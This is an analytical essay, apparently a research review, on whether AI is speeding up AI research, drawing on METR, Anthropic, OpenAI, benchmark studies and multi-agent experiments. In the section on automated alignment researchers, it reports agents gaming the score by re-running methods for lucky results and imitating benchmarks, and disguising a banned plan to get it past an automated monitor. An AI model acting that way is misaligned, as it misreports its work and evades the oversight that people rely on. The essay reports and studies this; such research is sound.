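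The objection is more serious for claims about the cause of the acceleration than for claims about its speed. Outsiders can compare benchmark results for the models Anthropic has released, but they have no similar way to check the 80% figure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for what caused the acceleration.

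The redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no significant evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is weak evidence against Lambert's prediction that friction will soon build up. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic gave it more detail, and it isn't confident in its current one. The finding also covers only a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think shortages of electricity or money may limit computing power later.

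### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. This is a much weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI ability becoming infinite in a finite time.

Cunningham and colleagues' model starts with algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing power to train a model to the same ability. On one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Each improvement can make the next one easier or harder to find. The researchers express this effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when algorithms get 1% better. If the elasticity were above 1, research would speed up even with the same number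 of researchers. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research.

AI adds a second loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. With some rearranging, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

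where

- $g_A/g_R$ is the return to research: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Effort includes people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers.
- $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.
- $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

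The product works much like Burtsev's $R_{AI}$: above 1, each gain leads to a larger one.

Suppose an AI that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the return to research is $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$. A 15% rise in effort therefore eventually leads to a 15% rise in efficiency. Other studies imply that each 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 index points, so a 15% rise adds about one. This matches the original gain, so the loop is just strong enough to sustain itself.

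Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. In that case, the loop returns

$$1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5 \approx 0.59$$

of a point, and the acceleration can't sustain itself. The difference between 9% and 15% is larger than it looks because the gains compound. Over ten index points, 15% per point makes research four times as productive, while 9% makes it only 2.4 times as productive.

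The 9% is probably too high, because it comes from reports of how much more engineers get done, and engineers' time is only one input to research. For example, a model that helps someone write experiments twice as fast doesn't double the number of chips available to run them. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing recently. They call the whole calculation very rough and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

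The 15% is just as uncertain. The table below recalculates it with different growth rates, keeping the rest of the model the same.

| Efficiency grows each year by | Research effort grows each year by | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

The first three efficiency rates are published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, a gain of 9% per point is already more than enough. The fivefold rate for research effort is illustrative, but effort may well be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If that much extra effort produces only the usual progress, each unit of effort contributes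 less, and AI has to help more to compensate.

### A doubling doesn't show that the loop sustains itself

METR's assessment, which came out seven weeks after this calculation, is compatible with it, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. With $R$ at 0.59, the sum $1/(1-R)$ from the previous section is about 2.4, so if staff and computing power keep growing as before, progress would eventually be about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without feedback. Doubling the pace requires an $R$ of only 0.5, and tripling it, the top of METR's range, requires 0.67.

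But a loop stronger than 1 would also double the pace before increasing it much further. The table shows three made-up companies that all start by gaining 10 index points a year.

| Year | Speed doubles once | Speed rises but levels off | Speed doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 17.5 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 18.8 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 | 19.4 | 160 |
| Total | 90 | 81 | 310 |

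After year 1, the company whose speed doubles once looks the same as the one whose speed doubles every year. By the end of year 4, the first has gained 90 points and the second 310. Speed can also rise every year and still have a limit. At the company whose speed levels off, each rise is half the size of the one before, so its speed never reaches 20.

METR had only about a year of data from after the change in October 2025, enough to show just the start of the trend that followed. It saw some evidence that certain growth rates had risen further recently, and it lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too low.

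The staff surveys might also indicate how strong the loop is, if they were reliable. If staff productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, and the new model is ten index points better, productivity rose by about 7% per point, which is below the threshold Cunningham and colleagues set. If the new model is five points better, the gain is about 15% per point, right at the threshold. But this calculation again treats individual productivity as the whole of research effort.

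METR's finding therefore makes strong feedback more plausible but does not show that it has passed the critical value. The finding also concerns a company that was still adding staff and chips, while the test for self-sustaining acceleration is what would happen if those inputs stopped growing.

### How a speed-up could run out

Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways a loop could start out strong enough and then weaken. AI may be able to improve only part of the training process, so the other parts come to limit overall progress. Or the part that AI improves may be close to a natural limit. For example, code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double in efficiency. They call the result a growth spurt, and they expect growth spurts because AI is likely to be better at some parts of model training than others.

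A speed-up could also last but stay narrow, because feedback in Cunningham and colleagues' model requires only the abilities that help improve algorithms. METR's measurements can't rule this out, since AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers. METR says it may be overestimating the acceleration for this reason, but it has also seen signs that AECI sometimes understates growth in what models can do in practice.

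Revenue could keep the process going for longer. More capable models earn more money, which pays for the chips and data needed to build even more capable ones. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening inside individual companies, but they leave it out of their calibration because larger economic loops work more slowly.

Faster revenue growth could mean that this loop is accelerating too, or only that faster-growing companies now earn a larger share of the total. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at eightfold a year in early 2026. As Todd points out, this can happen without any company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic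 became a larger part of it. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company has changed its pace. METR avoided this problem by following a single company, but its result depends on that company's unusual history.

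### How strong the loop is today

Ramez Naam's estimate, which predates METR's assessment, implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, so the loop would need to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure is comparable with Cunningham and colleagues', their estimate of 0.59 is much higher, and the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. At Naam's upper figure of 0.2, feedback makes progress only 25% faster, which conflicts with METR's assessment that AI accounts for most of a doubling. Either Naam's estimate is too low, at least for Anthropic, or something other than AI caused most of the speed-up, or the benchmark scores exaggerate it.

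The disagreement may be about how much engineers' productivity matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If people's work is also a third of research effort, making engineers 9% more productive raises the total by only about 3%. The loop then returns about 0.2 of a point, Naam's upper figure. For the loop to return 0.59, AI also has to help with the rest of research, for example by choosing experiments that make better use of the same chips.

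Other readers of METR's assessment think AI may already be close to runaway self-improvement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Mowshowitz also thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

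These extrapolations assume that speed keeps increasing, which one year of data can't establish. But sounding extreme is not a good reason to dismiss them. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. If METR's central estimate is right, both expectations were too low.

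Rachel Steratore, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, says that now is the time to prepare, despite the uncertainty. She was speaking in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?*, broadcast on 24 November 2026.

A second year of data would help, but it may be harder to interpret than the first. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI research capabilities of public models are also becoming harder to measure. Companies could settle more of the dispute by publishing some of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues most want to see how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how research spending is divided between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With those figures, researchers could recalculate the 9% and the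 15% without relying on engineers' impressions of their own productivity. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

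## How much of the research process AI can run alone

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, so people still take part in most of the work. Some parts of research need people much less than others. AI does best on tasks where a program can score the result, such as making code run faster, and worst at deciding what is worth studying.

### Engineering and optimisation

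Anthropic repeats one engineering test with every model it releases. It gives Claude the code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Karpathy's autoresearch agent worked in a similar way but tried to improve a different score. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

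The 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that engineers have already tuned presumably leaves much less, so the result doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times faster. A person given a month might also achieve a speedup well above 4 times. Comparing the two models is more informative, because they faced the same task eleven months apart.

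Public benchmarks for AI research mostly test similar skills. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts predictive-modeling contests. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. Agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they were scoring close to the maximum.

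Anthropic's best internal task-based tests of automated R&D have also saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report. A saturated test can still show that a model has an ability, but not how much better the next model is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem, that benchmarks like RE-Bench and MLE-bench cover only research with a known measure to improve.

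Agents' ability to run complete experiments also improved surprisingly quickly, partly because an agent must get every part of an experiment right to complete it. Steady improvement on each part can therefore look like a sudden jump in the share of experiments completed. *EXP-Bench* contains 461 tasks from 51 leading AI papers. Agents from 2025 scored 20–35% on separate parts of the work, such as designing an experiment or writing its code, but completed only 0.5% of whole experiments. If an experiment has four parts and an agent gets each one right 27% of the time, it gets all four right $0.27^4$, or about 0.5%, of the time. At 95% for each part, it would complete 81% of experiments.

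Everyday engineering is harder to score. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether its staff's coding sessions succeeded without anyone having to correct the agent. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours, when a person would have needed two or three days. A judge from the same model family may overrate the agent's work, and staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, but these seem unlikely to explain all of such a large rise.

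### Research problems with a known goal

Some research problems have a fixed goal and a fixed score but no obvious method. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project on one such problem, in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, but they worked for 800 hours in total, compared with perhaps 80 for two people in a week. Their method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

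In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems of this kind, each a known way for a model to misbehave: deception, hallucination (claims unsupported by a given source), concealing uncertainty, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model is reading).

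Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents couldn't see the test questions, and they couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

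$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. Closing half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would give an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore has to change the model's behaviour in general, not just its answers to one kind of question.

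On all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark none of the agents knew about. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea for the same benchmarks. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960 in model use, or about $4 an hour per agent. Eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

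Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of so many also rewards luck. If all 150 methods were equally good but chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still look about 5 points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Leading AI companies may also employ stronger researchers and give them more time and better resources.

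In a fairer test of human guidance, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents did about equally well either way. Agents may not need human help to choose a method once people have defined the problem and the scoring, though both groups had first read the same human-written literature.

Agents that work unattended also need monitoring for cheating. Claude models used as monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and others tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

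In the experiment closest to AI building its own successor, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model. This early version was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and hadn't yet had most of its usual safety training. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 training examples and reached 65% on an automated safety audit, close to the released model's 72%. But the audit covered only the ten failures, so a model could do well on it and still misbehave in ways that nobody had thought to test. The main limit on all these results is that the agents can only work on failures that have a benchmark.

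### Open research questions

Peer review is an unreliable way to judge research that can't be scored automatically. In 2025, developers submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop, and one passed the acceptance threshold. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

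Kirgis and colleagues tried a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the main research question from a good paper that wasn't yet public, gave it to an agent, and asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data it started with. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credit for renting chips, its own computer and full web access.

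The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 and the tables paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They liked the literature reviews and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early attempts. The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The tables agent used small or artificial datasets to reject six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time arguing that no good detector of the kind existed, a conclusion the reviewer called "a huge leap".

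Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats, narrowed their claims and carried on, where a person might have started again, even though both still had more than half of their model budget when they finished.

The agents did far better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashed machines and produced complete papers. People had to fix only one technical problem, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The collaborators were less surprised by the rejections, because their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

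Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time, they would fail twice in a row about half the time ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). The records of how the agents worked are more useful evidence, because the same failures appeared in two earlier pilot runs and in a repeat of the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The repeat also suggests that a bigger budget wouldn't have been enough. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose.

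The study had other weaknesses. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing, which may have pushed one towards its negative result. Two team members, Kapoor and Narayanan, were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all this and have published most of their records so that others can check. They also couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

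### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested research judgement on a smaller scale, by asking Claude what a researcher should do next. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude, from January to March 2026, when the researcher took an unhelpful detour. Several Claude models each suggested a next step after seeing only the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

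These are moments when the researcher had chosen badly, which makes the models look good. Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and there the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher goes wrong in a share $q$ of decisions, and the two percentages apply to Mythos Preview, its suggestion would be better in a share

$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

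of all decisions. This is above one half only if $q$ is above 68%. Replacing the researcher completely would therefore help only someone who was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. As a second opinion, the model could be useful much sooner, especially to a researcher who already suspects that something has gone wrong.

### Whole laboratories

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* proposed a way to measure how much work a company actually hands to AI, which separate tests can't show. The method is modelled on O*NET, the database that economists use to describe American jobs. It divides AI research into more than 60 tasks, grouped into six phases from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and rates how far AI has automated each task.

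| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up | Nearly everything |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Direct most of the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Does large parts of the task | Give close direction, make decisions and combine the parts |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
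| 5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Anthropic used the scale to build an index of its research, which its own models rated from Slack messages and other work records. In August 2026, 26% of the company's AI research and development was rated level 4, which Anthropic describes as work that Claude "leads", up from less than 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so nearly all of the rise came in the five months to August.

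Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. If 26% is at level 4 and none is at level 5, roughly two-thirds must be at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions. Even at level 4, a person makes the request, so Claude can lead about a quarter of the work without choosing any of the company's research goals.

The share may also rise without people giving up any of their existing work. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of software error, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have done it otherwise. If a measure counts such jobs, AI's share goes up because the total work has grown. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, which could help. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will have access to systems and data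 comparable to employees' access, which should let them check the ratings against the work itself.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a target it had set itself. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reads this as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace. That seems right, since an agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea adds as much to the figure as one that spends eight hours on a successful one.

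Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Longer projects would need more help. If half of all six-hour tasks were completed without help, independently of each other, a project made of four such tasks would be completed without help only about 6% of the time. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because its definition of an intern includes human direction, but it means the system usually can't work for a day without help.

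OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into the six phases of Epoch AI's scheme. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. Measuring by text probably understates planning, because a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI separately says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

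### Which steps still depend on people

People still choose the research problems and decide what counts as success. They are also often the ones who notice that a whole approach has failed, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly even after repeated warnings. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

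It is fairly certain that people do these jobs today. Anthropic and OpenAI both say so, even though claiming more automation would make their products look more impressive. Some doubt remains because the claim covers only what has been disclosed, and Sarma and colleagues note that AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI has automated or how many of their improvements come from AI-generated ideas.

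It is much less certain that people have to do these parts of the research. The best evidence that agents can't handle open questions comes from two papers, which tested models that are no longer the strongest. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer ones. Anthropic's next-step test suggests rapid improvement, but it covered a short period and used Claude as the judge. Agents may also need less judgement than a good researcher if they can try many more ideas, as they did on the ten alignment failures. This works only when each attempt takes little time and compute and something can score it reliably.

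People also disagree about how much the human part matters. Anthropic argues that major new ideas, such as the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work. If Anthropic is right, agents could drive much of AI progress without ever writing an original paper. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be essential for speeding up AI research, and say they don't know how much work on leading models depends on open-ended questions.

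But even with routine improvement, someone still has to choose the projects, and Lambert expects companies to leave that choice to people. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an "automated AI researcher", which according to Fortune (2026) could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. A more capable intern wouldn't necessarily meet that target, because an agent can get better at every task it receives and still depend on a person to choose the next one.

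## What coordinating many agents adds

A group of agents might complete a research project that one agent can't. But ten agents usually cost about ten times as much to run as one, so a group may do better only because it spent more. A fair comparison gives both the same budget. Coordination has added ability if the group then completes tasks that the single agent can't, but only speed if it completes the same tasks sooner.

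### Groups and single agents on equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this comparison with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested a single agent and four kinds of group:

- Independent agents work without communicating, and an aggregator joins their answers together without checking them.
- A centralised group has an orchestrator, an agent that splits up the task and checks the results.
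- A decentralised group debates as equals until its members agree.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator, but its members can also talk to each other.

Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over the models, and the change relative to the single agent.

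| Benchmark | One agent | Best kind of group | Change with the best kind | Change with the worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
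| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

On average, using a group of agents lowered performance by 0.3%. The small differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified mean little, because each arrangement attempted only 20 tasks there. The finance result is much too large to dismiss this way and looks like a real gain in ability.

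However, the budgets may not have been quite equal. Kim and colleagues report that centralised groups completed about as many tasks overall as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had only about a third as many successes per token. Both can be true if the messages between agents did not count towards the reasoning budget. In that case the groups used more tokens, and their advantage on finance at equal budgets would be smaller than 81%.

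### Why parallel tasks gain and sequential tasks lose

To assess a merger, an analyst must research the news and regulation, the companies' filings, and the effect on their operations. A single agent searched one source after another and covered too little. In a centralised group, three agents each researched one of these subjects, and the orchestrator combined their findings. None needed the others' results before starting.

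Dividing the work among agents did not help with crafting in Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised group of agents split this into three jobs: researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting. The recipe took one instant search and every agent could already see the inventory, so the split saved nothing, and the agents used tokens on messages instead of reasoning.

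Splitting a fixed token budget among several agents makes harder puzzles more difficult to solve. Suppose a puzzle takes 3,000 tokens of connected reasoning. One agent with 4,800 tokens can finish it. Three agents with 1,600 tokens each can finish it only by handing over partial work, and every handover uses tokens and loses detail.

Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns, $T$, rises faster than the number of agents, $n$:

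$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and the formula predicts about 157 for ten agents. With a budget of 4,800 tokens, each turn would shrink from about 670 tokens to about 30, roughly one sentence. The researchers conclude that on a fixed budget, agents have too little room to reason in groups of more than three or four. But when they tested groups of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, so the limit isn't the same for every model.

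Splitting up a task also removes a chance to catch mistakes. Independent agents completed 37.0% of tasks, compared with 46.6% for one agent. Kim and colleagues say that independent agents amplify errors 17-fold, but that figure measures extra work caused by failures during a run. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.2 times as high as with one agent.

A single agent's success rate also seems to matter. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room for improvement and coordination still adds overhead. PlanCraft is both sequential and above that cutoff, so results from six benchmarks can't fully separate the two explanations. The statistical evidence for the cutoff is also weaker when the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. If the cutoff is real, the advantage of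 groups on any given task should shrink as models improve, and groups would help mostly with tasks that a single agent usually fails.

Mixing different models in a group doesn't reliably improve its performance, though it could give the group more varied skills. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed groups on web search. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model, while those that debated as equals scored 2 points higher.

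### How groups fail

According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of groups of agents at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. Some came from the design of the group, such as sending a task to the wrong agent. In others, agents misunderstood each other or pursued conflicting aims, or nobody properly checked the result.

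*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures in groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In one group, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

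Cemri and colleagues thought that better models wouldn't be enough to fix these failures, because even organisations of very capable people can fail badly. An earlier version of their study also tried clearer roles and better orchestration, and *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that these weren't enough either. This is good evidence about how groups fail, but a list of failures can't show whether a single agent would have done better on the same tasks. Cemri and colleagues also based their prediction about better models on groups that used models that are now old.

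Larger groups of agents can waste tokens even when they succeed. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested groups of different sizes on building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. Beyond that size, both the tokens per agent and the total kept rising. A group of eight doesn't necessarily use the fewest tokens in total. If each of the eight used 40% as many tokens as a lone agent, the group would use 3.2 times as many as that agent.

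The extra tokens may still be worthwhile if the work finishes sooner. The trade-off between elapsed time and total tokens depends on how far a task can be split and how the agents are organised. Genewein and colleagues cite recent studies of this trade-off by Ord and by Qi and others.

### Autoresearch on sixteen chips

In *Scaling Autoresearch*, SkyPilot, a company that makes software for launching computing jobs, describes giving an autoresearch agent 16 chips instead of the usual one. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 produced valid results. At autoresearch's usual rate of 12 experiments an hour, one chip would have run 96 in that time.

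SkyPilot used only one agent, so the run is evidence about running experiments in parallel, not about coordinating agents. People often have this kind of result in mind, though, when they talk about swarms of AI researchers.

The agent lowered the model's prediction error (val_bpb) from 1.003 to 0.974. SkyPilot calculates from a simulation that a single chip would have taken about 72 hours, nine times as long. Since 700 experiments in a row would take about 70 hours, SkyPilot seems to have assumed that the agent would have chosen much the same experiments one at a time.

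SkyPilot argues that an agent running experiments one at a time wouldn't have reached the same result. With 16 chips, the agent tried six model widths at once, saw the trend and picked the best. An agent with one chip might have tried one slightly wider model, seen no improvement and moved on. Running experiments in parallel may therefore have produced a better result as well as a quicker one, but only a real sequential run could show this.

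Part of the improvement may have come from the hardware. Three of the 16 chips were faster H200s, which completed more training in each five-minute run, and identical code scored about 0.005 lower on them. If the starting score came from an H100 and the final score from an H200, the chip accounted for about a sixth of the 0.029 improvement. The agent noticed the difference without being told, and began screening ideas on the H100s and confirming the best ones on the H200s.

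Most of the later experiments also added little. The first 200 or so achieved about three-quarters of the improvement, and the last 200 almost none. Red Hat (2026), a software company, left autoresearch running unattended for 198 experiments and improved the score by 2.3%. SkyPilot's agent submitted more than four times as many and improved it by 2.9%. The setups differed, so this comparison is rough, but it fits the pattern of later experiments adding little.

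### A group of agents on the same task

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tested actual coordination on Karpathy's task. Their standard group has nine agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysts study past results and propose experiments, and the other six run them. No agent is in charge. The agents criticise each other's proposals on a shared forum before using chip time on them, keep a list of dead ends, and sort themselves into teams. When progress stalls, they discuss what to do next and may form new teams.

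The group reached a score of about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while a single autoresearch agent needed 65. The reported 1.9-fold speed-up compares these counts, so it measures experiments rather than hours. After 50 experiments each, the group had reached 0.9777 and the single agent 0.9790. That gap could easily be luck, because repeating the same training with a different random seed typically moves the score by about 0.0007. When Gao and colleagues ran the group three times, the worst run took 64 experiments to reach 0.9795, which is worse than the single agent's score after 65.

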